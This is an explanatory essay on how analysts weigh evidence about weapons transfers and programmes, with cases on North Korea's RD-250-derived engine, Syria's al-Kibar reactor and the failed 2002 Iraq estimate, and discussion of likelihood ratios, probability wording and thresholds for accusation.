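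Elleman, a missile analyst at the International Institute for Strategic Studies, traced the engine to the RD-250 by elimination. North Korea had never tested a series of smaller engines leading up to this one. No engine from the United States, France, China, Japan, India or Iran matched its appearance and performance, which left the former Soviet Union. Three Soviet engine families used similar propellants, and only the RD-250 had the right external features, including a cooling tube and a ring on the nozzle. Schiller adds that the gas generator, which drives the pump, sits beside the engine instead of above it, a rare arrangement. The exhaust pipe also has the RD-250's distinctive shape. A designer could have done these details differently, so the matches are good evidence that the design descends from the RD-250.

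Elleman's claim about who made the engine is weaker. He argued that running the RD-250 with one chamber requires a new or modified turbopump, which only engineers with long experience of the engine could have made. Such people worked at Energomash in Russia and Yuzhnoye in Ukraine, so he concluded that the engines came from there, probably through smugglers and within the previous two years. In April 2016 North Korea was still testing a pair of R-27 engines for its ICBM. Its Musudan missile, which uses the same engine, failed repeatedly that year, and the new engine appeared in September. Yuzhnoye was close to financial collapse at the time. This timing fits a hurried purchase, but also a domestic project that had gone unseen for years. Visitors had also told Elleman that a university near Yuzhnoye displayed a single-chamber version and that a local engineer had boasted of producing it.

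Ukraine denied the reported transfer. Turchynov wrote in *Report of Secretary of the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine* that the Yuzhmash factory had stopped making RD-250s in 1991 and dismantled the production line in 1994. He accounted for 30 stored engines that Ukraine had sent to Russia in ten space rockets, and for nine more in three rockets that Ukraine had bought back. The only engine he listed outside a rocket was an incomplete dummy for teaching or display. He also argued that the North Korean engine could not be an RD-250 because it had one chamber, though he conceded that it might contain RD-250 components.

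Turchynov had an obvious interest in this answer, and he accused Russian intelligence of using Elleman to discredit Ukraine. The account of two Ukrainian propulsion veterans in RussianSpaceWeb's *The RD-250 engine at the center of an international storm* is more persuasive. Ukraine needed RD-250s for a joint space project with Brazil, spent more than a decade trying to obtain them and could not restart production. When officials searched the factory, they found no combustion chamber fit to fly. A plant in that position is unlikely to have been making a new version for smugglers. But the search does not rule out engines from Russian warehouses, which Elleman had also named as a possible source.

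Other analysts thought that North Korea had built the engine itself. An expert in RUSI's *Ukraine denies selling North Korea nuclear missile engines* (2017) asked why North Koreans educated in the Soviet Union could not do what Soviet scientists had done 60 years earlier. RFE/RL's *North Korea Makes Own Rocket Engines, Does Not Need Ukraine Technology* reports that US intelligence officials told Reuters the country was "not reliant on imports of engines". The engine could still have a Soviet design, since North Korea could have built it from acquired drawings or copied a few samples.

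Schiller objects that North Korea ran too few tests to have developed the engines itself. Soviet engineers fired the RD-250 family on test stands 1,860 times in six years, while outsiders know of only two such firings in North Korea before the Hwasong-12 flew. He thinks satellites would have noticed a programme of several hundred tests, so someone else must have developed and built the engines. This inference from absence is reasonable, but the Soviet total is a poor guide to how many tests a copyist needs. Many of those firings were spent finding and curing a destructive vibration in the chambers. The cure involved ignition timing, where a mismatch of 0.02 seconds could decide whether a firing succeeded. A team with the final drawings would not have needed to repeat that work. However, the Ukrainians had the drawings and still could not restart production.

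In November 2017 North Korea flew the larger Hwasong-15, whose engine had two chambers and one turbopump, like the original RD-250. This answered Turchynov's point about the single chamber and strengthened the case for a Soviet design. But the chambers swivelled to steer the missile, unlike the original's, so someone had altered the design considerably. In 2018 the UN's panel of sanctions experts published a side-by-side comparison of the two engines. According to Interfax-Ukraine's *UN report contains no evidence of presence of Ukrainian-made elements*, Yuzhmash replied that the panel had mentioned possible elements of the Soviet engine but had not shown that any came from Ukraine.

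North Korea has since flown the larger Hwasong-17, apparently with more engines of the same family. Continued use is somewhat more likely if the country makes the engines than if it bought a limited stock, but a large enough stock could also explain the flights. There is good evidence that the design is derived from a Soviet one, but recent manufacture in Ukraine is doubtful, and nobody has publicly shown whether North Korea bought its first engines or built them. An engine recovered from the sea might answer that question. When South Korea recovered the first stage of an Unha-3 in 2012, it found parts from Britain, Switzerland, the United States, China and the former Soviet Union.

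### How good is a report of a transfer?

Reports that one state has supplied another vary widely in quality. The weakest come from officials who will not give their names or explain how they know. In August 2017 the New York Times reported that classified US assessments agreed with Elleman. A day later, other US officials told Reuters that North Korea could make the engines, but did not say what they based this on (UNIAN's *N. Korea likely can make missile engines without imports*). Readers had no way to choose between the two accounts. Several newspapers carrying the same story may also all rely on a single source.

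Shipping and payment records are better evidence because other people can check them. After the 2012 parade, a blog reader found an October 2010 announcement by a Chinese state company that it had sold heavy trucks of the same model to a foreign buyer for 30 million yuan (about $4.7 million). NTI used the announcement to reconstruct the sale. The announcement alone did not prove a military transfer, and China later told UN investigators that it had sold North Korea the trucks to carry timber. Records can also be forged, as were the documents about Iraqi uranium purchases in Niger.

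Captured or recovered goods are stronger evidence still, especially if they carry serial numbers, dates or other makers' marks. For example, Sue and colleagues counted 45 bolts around the nozzle of the missile that hit Kharkiv and 20 on its front hatch, the same arrangement as in North Korean photographs of the factory that makes the Hwasong-11. One part had a handwritten Korean letter on it. Others carried the number "1120801", which the investigators read as 1 August 2023, because year 112 of North Korea's calendar is 2023.

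The investigators also checked whether the missile was a Russian Iskander-M, the closest Russian equivalent. The Iskander is narrower at the base, and its steering mounts are rounded, while the mounts on this missile were trapezoidal. It also often has other fittings beside the mounts. They found no Cyrillic lettering. Russia dismissed their report as "made-to-order", but any explanation without a North Korean missile would have to account for the bolts, the mounts and the markings together.

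A maker's mark identifies a part's manufacturer, which may not be its supplier. Many of the electronic components in the wreck appeared to be Western, but that does not mean Western governments were arming North Korea. Some of the marks were probably false. One capacitor carried the name "Rnboycan", an imitation of the Japanese brand Rubycon.

A laboratory match can be the strongest evidence. SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute, defines nuclear forensics as analysing nuclear material to work out its history. The mix of isotopes and impurities in a sample is much harder to fake than a label. But a true match requires a reference sample from the suspected source, and governments sometimes report a match when they have only ruled out other possible sources.

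### The uranium in Libya

When Libya gave up its secret nuclear programme at the end of 2003, it had uranium hexafluoride for its centrifuges. The IAEA established that Libya had acquired the uranium from abroad. Press reports in 2004 pointed to North Korea as the supplier, and in early 2005 US officials said they were nearly certain of this, according to The Electricity Forum's *Tests Said to Tie Deal on Uranium to North Korea*.

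They had two pieces of laboratory evidence, which the Carnegie Endowment (2005) described that February. One was the uranium's isotopic composition. The share of uranium-235 in natural uranium is nearly the same everywhere, but the share of uranium-234 varies slightly between ore deposits. American scientists could compare Libya's uranium with samples from other countries and rule those countries out. They had no North Korean uranium hexafluoride for comparison, so the case for North Korea rested largely on eliminating other sources.

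An argument by elimination depends on how complete the list of possible suppliers is. Suppose analysts start by giving North Korea a 30 percent chance of being the source, all the other known suppliers 60 percent between them, and some supplier they have not thought of 10 percent. If the tests rule out every other known supplier, North Korea's chance rises to 30/(30 + 10), or 75 percent, which is still well short of near certainty. To reach 95 percent, the analysts would have to start by giving an unknown supplier less than a 2 percent chance.

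The second piece of evidence was a real match, but for the containers rather than their contents. The Washington Times (2005) reported that traces of radioactive material on several canisters came from Yongbyon. That is good evidence that the canisters, or something that touched them, had been there. It doesn't show where they were filled or who sold them to Libya.

In March 2005 the Washington Post reported a different account. Two unnamed officials said that North Korea had supplied the uranium to Pakistan, that Pakistan had sold it to Libya, and that Washington had no evidence that North Korea knew of the sale to Libya. If so, the laboratories may have been right about the uranium's origin while the government was wrong to describe the deal as a North Korean sale to Libya. Because this account came from unnamed officials, the public evidence does not settle who sold what to whom.

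### Missiles for Iran and air defences for North Korea

There is even less evidence for the reported sale of BM-25 missiles, also known as Musudans, to Iran. In December 2005 the German newspaper Bild, citing German intelligence, reported that Iran had bought 18 of them from North Korea. A US diplomatic cable from February 2010, later published by WikiLeaks, gave the number as 19 but also recorded that Russian officials doubted the missile existed and asked for evidence. North Korea did not show the missile in public until a parade in October 2010.

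The cable shows what American officials believed, but not why. No shipping record, captured missile or photograph of a BM-25 in Iran has become public. 38 North's *North Korea-Iran Missile Cooperation* (2016) draws on interviews with Russian and Ukrainian specialists who had worked in Iran in the late 1990s. They suggested that cooperation between Iran and North Korea was isolated, and that Iran kept its missile projects so separate that close technical work with North Korea would have been difficult. In 2017 Iran tested the Khorramshahr, whose engine many analysts trace to the R-27, the Soviet missile behind the Musudan. The test makes it more likely that some of the technology reached Iran, but a few engines or drawings would explain the Khorramshahr's engine as well as 19 complete missiles would.

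In May 2025 the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), which 11 governments set up after Russia ended the UN panel's work, reported that Russia had transferred at least one Pantsir, a vehicle with guns and missiles for shooting down aircraft, to North Korea. The team relies mainly on information from its member governments, international organisations and private researchers. Its claim is stronger than a remark by one unnamed official because several governments have publicly endorsed it, but outsiders can't inspect the vehicle as they inspected the missile in Kharkiv. Photographs of a North Korean destroyer from April 2025 show a weapon mount that resembles the naval Pantsir. This fits the report, though North Korea could have copied the mount. The transfer is credible, but public evidence does not independently confirm it.

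### From hardware to a working weapon

Even a well-documented transfer shows only that the recipient has the goods. To use them, the recipient may also need propellant, spare parts, launch equipment, trained crews and a warhead that fits. It also has to know that the hardware works. An American company that wanted to fly old Russian rocket engines ran about 15 series of ground tests over three years, with direct Russian help, to make sure they were fit for use (38 North's *Where's That North Korean ICBM Everyone Was Talking About?* (2015)). A state that buys smuggled engines may not have such help.

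Libya had centrifuges and uranium, but was still years from a bomb when it gave them up. The Hwasong-14 had flown twice when Elleman wrote about it, but he did not consider it ready for military use. North Korea had yet to prove the missile's guidance and reliability, or to show that a warhead could survive re-entry into the atmosphere.

The Musudan shows that a country can have a missile's technology long before it can fly the missile successfully. North Korea acquired the R-27 technology in the 1990s, showed the missile in 2010 and did not achieve a successful flight until June 2016. Schiller counts one success in nine attempts, including unconfirmed attempts. If Iran did receive 19 of these missiles in 2005, it bought them 11 years before North Korea first flew one successfully.

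## How are separate clues combined into one judgement?

Analysts rarely have only one clue. They may have a satellite image, a record of an equipment order and a defector's story, each too weak to settle the question. Multiplying the clues' likelihood ratios works only if the clues are independent, which is often hard to know.

Suppose analysts give a country a 5 percent chance of building a secret reactor, or odds of 1 to 19. They then receive three independent clues with likelihood ratios of 4, 3 and 5. Their product is 60, so the odds rise to 60 to 19 and the probability to about 76 percent.

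Clues are independent in this sense if one does not make another more likely, whether we assume the reactor exists or assume it does not. A satellite image of cooling pipes and a customs record of a graphite shipment probably qualify. Three reports from different agencies that all rely on the same defector do not, because all three would still arrive if he were lying. If his story has a ratio of 5, the odds rise only to 5 to 19, or about 21 percent. An analyst who mistook the reports for three separate clues would conclude from one man's story that the reactor probably exists.

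Many clues are partly dependent. In that case the analyst has to work out each new ratio given the clues already counted:

ratio for clue 2 = probability of clue 2 if there is a reactor and clue 1 has appeared ÷ probability of clue 2 if there is no reactor and clue 1 has appeared

Suppose the second clue has a ratio of 3 by itself but only 1.5 after the first, and the third has a ratio of 5 by itself but only 1.2 after the other two. The combined ratio is then 4 × 1.5 × 1.2, or 7.2, and the probability is about 27 percent. In practice, the hard part is finding out where each report came from, which intelligence services often hide even from their own analysts.

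### The building at al-Kibar

On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a large building near al-Kibar, in the desert of eastern Syria. Syria denied that it was a nuclear facility. In April 2008 US officials presented evidence that it was a nearly finished reactor. The transcript, *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), shows how they combined that evidence to make their case.

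The earliest evidence US intelligence had was of contacts between North Korean nuclear organisations and senior Syrian officials, which it eventually dated back to about 1997. By 2003 analysts judged that the contacts were probably nuclear-related, but they did not know what the two countries were building or where. In 2005 they received indications of a joint project in the Deir ez-Zor region. A search of satellite images found the building, but its exterior was already complete. It had no visible cooling system, heavy ventilation or large electricity supply, the features that would have identified it as a reactor.

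In the spring of 2007 the United States obtained dozens of photographs taken on the ground, inside and outside the building, over time. Some showed a steel liner for the reactor vessel, with a network of small pipes for cooling water. Others showed the top of the vessel before workers poured concrete around its vertical tubes for control rods and refuelling.

The officials would not name their source, so analysts had to check that the photographs showed this building. They matched the windows, doors and holes in the walls with the satellite images. One interior picture showed a duct leading out through a window, and the same duct was visible from above.

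The building in the photographs also strongly resembled the plutonium reactor at Yongbyon. Its tubes were arranged similarly, and it had a similar profile before Syria added thin outer walls and a false roof. The officials said that only North Korea had built gas-cooled, graphite-moderated reactors in the previous 35 years. A reporter objected that this was the old British Calder Hall design, which had long been public, so Syria might have copied it without help. The resemblance does not rule that out, but contacts between Syria and North Korea make it less plausible. The officials had a picture of the head of Yongbyon's fuel plant in Syria with the head of the Syrian Atomic Energy Commission. They also had evidence that North Korea had sent cargo, probably to al-Kibar, in 2006.

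Finally, the officials looked for a civilian explanation. No power lines left the building, so it was not generating electricity. It was less suitable for research than facilities Syria already had. Pipes brought water from the Euphrates, but the site had no turbines or fuel storage for an oil-fired power station, and no outgoing pipes for irrigation or water treatment. These checks affect the denominator of the likelihood ratio, because the other clues count for more when fewer civilian buildings would look like this one.

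These clues were not fully independent. Most of the likeness to Yongbyon came from the ground photographs, so if someone had forged them, much of the likeness would have been false too. The photographs' match with the satellite images was good evidence against forgery. Syria accidentally provided another check when it demolished the ruins in October 2007. The blasts exposed heavy concrete structures where analysts' computer model had put the reactor vessel, the heat-exchanger rooms and the probable fuel pool, so a forger would have needed to know the building's interior very well.

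### Sure of the reactor, less sure of the bomb

The officials had told President Bush four things, and they rated the evidence for each separately. They had high confidence both that the building was a reactor and that North Korea and Syria had cooperated on nuclear matters for a decade. At the time of the strike, they had only medium confidence that North Koreans were helping to build this reactor. Their confidence rose later, partly because a high-level North Korean delegation visited Syria soon after the attack and North Korean advisers probably helped assess the damage.

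The fourth statement was that the reactor was meant to supply a nuclear weapons programme. The officials had low confidence in this, which confused the reporters because the officials also said they believed it. One explained, "We believe it, but it's low based on the physical evidence." A confidence level rates how good the evidence behind a judgement is, not how probable the judgement is. The officials considered a weapons programme likely because they could think of no other use for the plutonium, but their confidence was low because they had reached this conclusion by elimination.

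They had not found the other parts of such a programme. A weapon requires a reprocessing plant to separate the plutonium from the spent fuel, and there was none in the al-Kibar region. They had nothing to report about work on a weapon design, and no information to share when a reporter asked where the uranium for the fuel would come from.

The White House's public *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008), released that day, gave less detail about these differences. It said there was "good reason to believe" that the reactor was not for peaceful purposes. This accurately described what officials believed but left out how little direct evidence they had.

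### What inspectors found by 2026

Syria let IAEA inspectors sample the site in June 2008, and the samples contained particles of processed natural uranium. Syria suggested that the particles came from Israeli munitions. The agency thought this unlikely because uranium munitions normally contain depleted uranium, which has a different isotopic composition. In 2011 the agency concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor, and its board found Syria in breach of its obligations.

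The investigation then made little progress until the last year of Bashar al-Assad's rule. In 2024, inspectors took samples at three locations connected with the reactor, and the samples from one location contained many particles of processed uranium (Arms Control Association, 2025). Some of the particles were consistent with a step in turning uranium concentrate into uranium oxide.

After Assad fell, Syria's new government gave inspectors access, and in July 2026 it told the IAEA about a hidden store of nuclear material. US officials had described the material to Axios as uranium oxide, according to *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA* (Davenport, 2026). It turned out to be uranium metal. Inspectors had to tear down walls and go through narrow passages to reach it, according to *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says* (Liechtenstein,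 2026).

Zappei (2026) reports in *Syria site infrastructure 'consistent with nuclear reactor'* that Syria had about 73 tonnes of uranium, 55 tonnes in fuel rods and the rest in scrap and waste. The core of the Yongbyon reactor holds about 50 tonnes, so Syria had roughly enough fuel for one reactor of that size. The IAEA also identified the plant in Syria where the fuel was made. Sceptics in 2008 had reasonably asked where the fuel was, but nobody had searched the place where Syria hid it, so the failure to find it was weak evidence against a reactor.

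Excavation at al-Kibar has also uncovered cooling equipment that fits a reactor. News agencies describe the IAEA's confidential report slightly differently. Zappei writes that the agency confirmed its earlier finding of a gas-cooled, graphite-moderated reactor under construction, while Reuters' *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities* uses the older wording, "very likely". The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (c)* (2026) adds that the agency confirmed a similarity to Yongbyon. On 9 September the IAEA's board ended Syria's formal non-compliance.

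The purpose of the reactor is still disputed. Grossi, the agency's head, said that it was almost complete and very efficient at making material for nuclear weapons, but that the former government's intentions "cannot be judged" (Murphy, 2026, *Syrian nuclear reactor could have been useful for weapons, IAEA chief says*). Robert Kelley, a former director of IAEA inspections, told AFP that there was "no evidence of any weapons programme" in Syria and suggested that the plutonium may have been for North Korea (Arab News, *Syria no longer under UN nuclear watchdog probe*). US officials had considered that possibility in 2008 and concluded that Syria was building the reactor for itself and that North Korea's motive was money.

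The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog board wraps up probe into Syria’s past* (2026) reports that inspectors visited a site for planned reprocessing, a newer finding that makes the weapons explanation somewhat more likely. A plan to separate plutonium in Syria would supply one of the missing steps, though a customer abroad could also want separated plutonium. Farrey (2026), in *Syria*, a British statement to the board, treats the reactor as established but asks for more information about the uranium's origin. Almost two decades of further evidence have strongly supported the high rating for the reactor, and the low rating for a weapons programme still looks sensible.

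### Iraq in October 2002

The officials at the Syria briefing said they had tried to separate evidence from assessment because of lessons from "previous experience". They did not name Iraq, but it was the obvious example. In October 2002 US intelligence agencies wrote in a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of joint judgement, that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Most of them also agreed that it was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. After the invasion of March 2003, American teams searched for well over a year and found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme.

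Three inquiries explain much of what went wrong. The US Senate's intelligence committee and a British committee under Lord Butler both reported in July 2004. A presidential commission under Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reported in March 2005.

Aluminium tubes were the main evidence for an Iraqi nuclear programme. Iraq had tried to buy tens of thousands of strong aluminium-alloy tubes, 81 millimetres in diameter and 900 millimetres long. The CIA argued that they were for centrifuge rotors, because the alloy was expensive and the tolerances were stricter than a rocket seemed to need. The Energy Department, whose laboratories had the government's best centrifuge experts, disagreed. Iraq had already used tubes of the same alloy and dimensions for an artillery rocket, and an American rocket used the same alloy with similar tolerances. The walls were also about three times too thick for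 the centrifuge design the CIA had in mind, and Iraq's earlier centrifuge work had moved on to better materials.

If Iraq would have ordered the same tubes for rockets, the order was about as likely without a nuclear programme as with one, so it should hardly have changed the odds that Iraq had one. The Energy Department still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, relying on weaker evidence. Only the State Department's intelligence bureau rejected that conclusion.

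Reports of mobile laboratories were the main evidence that Iraq was producing biological weapons. Almost all the detail came from an Iraqi engineer in Germany, codenamed Curveball, who said he had worked on factories mounted on trucks. German intelligence questioned him and passed on about a hundred reports, but would not let the Americans interview him. The US agencies cited three other sources as support, but two of them supplied little information. US military intelligence had already labelled the third a fabricator, but nobody withdrew his report.

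Satellite images also contradicted part of Curveball's story by showing a wall where he said the trailers drove in and out of a building. Analysts supposed that the wall was temporary or that Iraq had put it there to deceive them. Some officers of the CIA's clandestine service apparently expressed doubts about Curveball in December 2002, after the estimate had come out (Jervis, 2006, *Reports, politics, and intelligence failures*). Curveball admitted in 2011 that he had made the story up.

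In the spring of 2002, satellites photographed tanker trucks at Iraqi ammunition depots. Analysts thought they were decontamination vehicles that accompanied chemical munitions, which supported the claim that Iraq had restarted production of chemical weapons. The trucks could also have been water or fire trucks, which any ammunition depot needs. The Silberman–Robb commission also found that the United States had begun photographing suspected sites much more often, so some of the apparent increase in activity may only have been an increase in pictures. If a tanker visits a depot one day in ten, ten images a year will show about one visit and fifty will show about five, even though the tanker comes no more often.

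**The claim about uranium from Niger** was a minor part of the estimate but became famous after President Bush mentioned African uranium in his January 2003 State of the Union address. A foreign intelligence service had reported in 2001 and 2002 that Iraq had agreed to buy hundreds of tonnes. In October 2002 the US embassy in Rome received documents that seemed to support these reports. But the reports had drawn on the same documents, so together they counted as a single clue, and the IAEA later showed that the documents were forgeries. The State Department's bureau had called the claims "highly dubious" in the estimate.

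The Butler committee still thought Britain's own claim was well founded. British intelligence had separate information that Iraqi officials had visited Niger in 1999, and uranium made up almost three-quarters of Niger's exports. This is a reason to suspect that Iraq was interested in uranium, but it does not show that Iraq bought any. The Iraqi envoy said he had gone to deliver an invitation to Niger's president.

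### How the doubts were lost

The Senate committee called one of the main errors "layering", in which analysts based a new judgement on an older one without carrying over the older one's uncertainty. Suppose an analyst is 70 percent sure that a truck at a depot is a decontamination vehicle. If it is, she thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the depot is moving chemical weapons. If both are true, she thinks there is a 70 percent chance that Iraq has restarted production. Each step sounds fairly safe, but the chance that all three are right is only 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 percent. A colleague who treats her conclusion as established drops all of that doubt without knowing it.

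The committee also found a shared assumption that Iraq had weapons, which affected how analysts read everything else. They counted ambiguous evidence in its favour, and tended to count missing evidence the same way, as a sign of good concealment. If evidence is read like this, no observation can make the assumption less likely. The New York Times reported in 2004 that relatives of Iraqi scientists had told the CIA before the war that the programmes were over, but the agency had not passed this on to the president. The assumption was understandable in origin, since the agencies had badly underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991. Butler's committee saw a similar overreaction in Britain, where worst-case estimates lost their caveats and became the prevailing view.

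The public statements left out further doubts that the classified documents had included. The British government's dossier of September 2002 said that Iraq could use some chemical or biological weapons within 45 minutes of an order. Butler's committee concluded that the claim should not have appeared without an explanation of what it referred to; officials believed it concerned battlefield weapons. The committee also thought the dossier left out warnings about how limited the intelligence was.

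US Vice President Cheney said he knew "with absolute certainty" that Iraq was buying equipment for a nuclear weapon, while CIA reports at the time used phrases such as "suggested" and "could mean". *Justifying the War in Iraq* (Jamieson, 2007) takes this comparison from the New York Times. It also quotes a September 2003 letter in which the two leaders of the House intelligence committee wrote that the intelligence agencies had treated the lack of proof that weapons "had been destroyed" as proof that they still existed.

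The Carnegie Endowment's *The Intelligence Bell Curve* (2003) argued that the official assessments became much more alarming in 2002, apparently without any new evidence. Defense Secretary Rumsfeld told Congress after the war that the government had seen the existing evidence "in a dramatic new light" because of the attacks of 11 September 2001. But later inquiries found that the agencies had received new reports since 2000, including Curveball's stories, the tube orders and the images of trucks, though these reports were poor. Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, said that officials had "connected a lot of dots from multiple sources". Combining clues in this way is reasonable if they are independent and each helps answer the question. In this case, many came from one informant, and others would have looked much the same if Iraq had had no weapons.

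### Would better analysis have changed the answer?

Robert Jervis, a political scientist who had studied earlier intelligence failures for the CIA, thought that the analysts behind the estimate had not tested alternative hypotheses, had ignored negative evidence and had shown "rampant" confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and overvalue evidence that supports what one already believes. But he criticised the inquiries for assuming, with hindsight, that good methods would have produced the correct answer. He argued that better analysis would have made the agencies less certain but would not have reversed their conclusion.

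His reason was that the conclusion was plausible. Iraq had made chemical weapons and used them in the 1980s, had lied to inspectors, and had accepted years of costly sanctions rather than cooperate fully. The simplest explanation was that Saddam Hussein had something to hide. In fact, he had got rid of the weapons but did not want to look defenceless, especially to Iran. An analyst who proposed this in 2002 would have had little evidence for it.

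The multiplication rule shows how Jervis could be right. Suppose Iraq's history alone justified a 60 percent chance that it had banned weapons, or odds of 3 to 2. If analysts then treated three clues as independent and multiplied the odds by 4 for each, the odds would rise to 96 to 1, or 99 percent. If each clue should have multiplied the odds by only 1.2, the probability would be about 72 percent. Iraq would still probably have had weapons, but there would be more than a one-in-four chance that it had none.

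This argument is more convincing for chemical weapons than for a nuclear programme. The nuclear conclusion relied heavily on the aluminium tubes, and the State Department's intelligence bureau judged that the same evidence did not add up to a compelling case. The argument also applies only to what analysts knew in October 2002, before UN inspectors returned to Iraq that November and began reporting their findings.

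Jervis also doubted some of the proposed remedies, including the "red team", a group that argues against the prevailing view. He pointed out that Israeli intelligence had used one on Iraq and that its arguments had persuaded no one.

### Testing a method for weighing hypotheses

Another proposed remedy is the analysis of competing hypotheses, which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA and described in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). The analyst lists all the reasonable hypotheses, then all the important evidence and arguments, including things that should have appeared but did not. The analyst enters these in a table with one column for each hypothesis and one row for each piece of evidence. The analyst then works across each row, judging how consistent that evidence is with every hypothesis, rather than down a column looking for support for a favourite.

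The analyst gives little or no weight to evidence that is consistent with every hypothesis, because it cannot help to choose between them. The leading hypothesis is the one with the least evidence against it, which may not be the one with the most in its favour. The analyst then checks whether the result depends on a few pieces of evidence that could be wrong or deceptive, and records which future observations would change it.

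For Iraq in 2002, the table might have had one column for "Iraq has banned weapons" and another for "Iraq has destroyed them but wants others to wonder". It would have shown that the tubes, the tankers and Iraq's incomplete records were consistent with both. But an analyst who doesn't check where the evidence came from can count one source several times, by giving separate rows to Curveball's reports and the reports that repeat him. The table also has no obvious place for the prior probability.

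Intelligence agencies taught Heuer's method for years with little evidence that it worked. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Lehner, Adelman and colleagues, 2008) reports one of the early experiments, with 24 participants, some of whom had worked as intelligence analysts. They had to explain a 1989 explosion that had several possible causes, in a gun turret of the battleship USS Iowa, using evidence they received in batches. Only some of them used Heuer's method. It reduced confirmation bias, but only among people without professional experience in analysis, and with so few participants that difference could easily be due to chance.

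*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) describes a larger test with 50 working intelligence analysts. Half had just been trained in Heuer's method and had to use it, and the others could work as they liked. Each analyst received information about four fictional tribes, including their sizes and how common certain characteristics were in each, and estimated the probability that a particular person belonged to each tribe. Because the researchers had chosen the numbers, they could calculate the correct probabilities. The group using the method was better at judging which information was useful, but the other group's probabilities were slightly more accurate.

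Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) examined the written work of 50 analysts, apparently the same ones, so their paper is not a fully independent confirmation. The analysts trained in the method did not follow all its steps. The evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have made judgements less consistent. In a separate experiment, Whitesmith (2019) found that the method did not reduce confirmation bias.

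In a later experiment, Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020) gave people evidence, some of which was correlated and so could be double-counted. They compared Heuer's method with a step-by-step version of the multiplication rule. Neither improved accuracy or helped people allow for the correlation. Knowing the rule is evidently not enough if people still have to judge for themselves how much two clues overlap.

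These were short exercises with artificial material. They did not test whether a table helps a team over several months or helps a supervisor find a weak assumption. An agency may also want a written record of the reasoning for its own sake. But the exercises give no good reason to trust a conclusion more because an analyst reached it using the method.

Simple arithmetic did much better. In the 2018 experiment, many analysts gave probabilities for the four tribes that did not add up to 100 percent. Adjusting each analyst's numbers to total 100 percent and then combining different analysts' answers cut the average error by 61 percent. Combining works because one person's mistakes partly cancel another's. It would have helped less with Iraq, where most analysts started from the same assumption and many relied on the same engineer in Germany.

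## How strong must the evidence be before a weapon or test is said to exist?

When analysts put a probability into words, readers may take the words to mean something else. In 1951 the CIA's estimates office, which the historian Sherman Kent helped run, wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". When a State Department official asked what this meant, Kent put the chance of an attack at about 65 percent. The official had assumed it was much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase with him, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

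In 1964 Kent published a list that gave each phrase a range of probabilities. US agencies now follow a similar list in Intelligence Community Directive 203, whose current ranges date from 2015.

| Kent's phrase | Percent | Directive 203's phrase | Percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| almost certain | 87–99 | almost certain | 95–99 |
| | | very likely | 80–95 |
| probable | 63–87 | likely, or probable | 55–80 |
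| chances about even | 40–60 | roughly even chance | 45–55 |
| probably not | 20–40 | unlikely | 20–45 |
| | | very unlikely | 5–20 |
| almost certainly not | 2–12 | almost no chance | 1–5 |

The lists differ slightly. Kent would have called an 85 percent chance "probable", but an analyst who follows the directive would call it "very likely".

A list like this also does little to help readers who don't have it in front of them. Wintle and colleagues (2019) gave 924 people short passages containing the directive's phrases and asked what probabilities they took the phrases to mean. When people saw only the words, their answers matched the directive's bands 32 percent of the time. Printing the range in brackets after the phrase raised this to 66 percent. Putting the list behind a link or in a pop-up box made little difference, probably because few people looked at it.

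The directive treats confidence separately from probability. US officials did the same when they thought a Syrian weapons programme was likely but had low confidence in that judgement. Confidence can also be high when the probability is only moderate, as when someone who has examined a coin is confident that the chance of heads is 50 percent. To avoid confusion, the directive forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence.

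### Reasonable grounds and reasonable doubt

Investigators and courts decide when to make an accusation by using a threshold, which a scale of probabilities does not provide. They usually express this threshold in words as well.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) asks whether there are "reasonable grounds" to believe that an attack took place. Investigators meet this standard when they have a reliable body of information, consistent with other material, that would persuade an ordinarily careful person. In March 2019 they reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon in the Syrian town of Douma a year earlier. They relied on witnesses, laboratory samples and studies of two gas cylinders. They did not say who was responsible, because that was outside their mandate. In January 2023 a separate OPCW team found reasonable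 grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinders.

Criminal courts require stronger evidence. At the International Criminal Court, reasonable grounds are enough for an arrest warrant, but judges can convict only if they are sure beyond reasonable doubt. The lower standard suits investigators because their findings usually lead to further inquiry, while a conviction can put someone in prison. The OPCW has no official percentage for its standard, and courts generally refuse to give one for theirs. When a researcher asked US federal judges in the early 1980s what probability "beyond reasonable doubt" meant, their answers averaged about 90 percent.

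### What each mistake would cost

There is a way to derive such a threshold. Suppose officials think there is a probability p that a country held a secret test. If they accuse it, there is a 1 − p chance that they have made a false accusation. If they stay silent, there is a chance p that they have let a real test pass. The expected costs are:

accusing: (1 − p) × cost of a false positive

staying silent: p × cost of a false negative

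Accusing is better when its expected cost is lower. Rearranged, that condition is:

p > cost of a false positive ÷ (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative)

If a false accusation does four times as much harm as a miss, the threshold for accusing is a probability of 4/(4 + 1), or 80 percent. If the harm of a miss is counted as 1, then at a probability of 70 percent, accusing has an expected harm of 0.3 × 4, or 1.2, and staying silent has an expected harm of 0.7. At 90 percent the figures are 0.4 and 0.9, so the officials should accuse.

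The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the probability of guilt needed to convict is 10/11, or about 91 percent, which is close to the judges' average.

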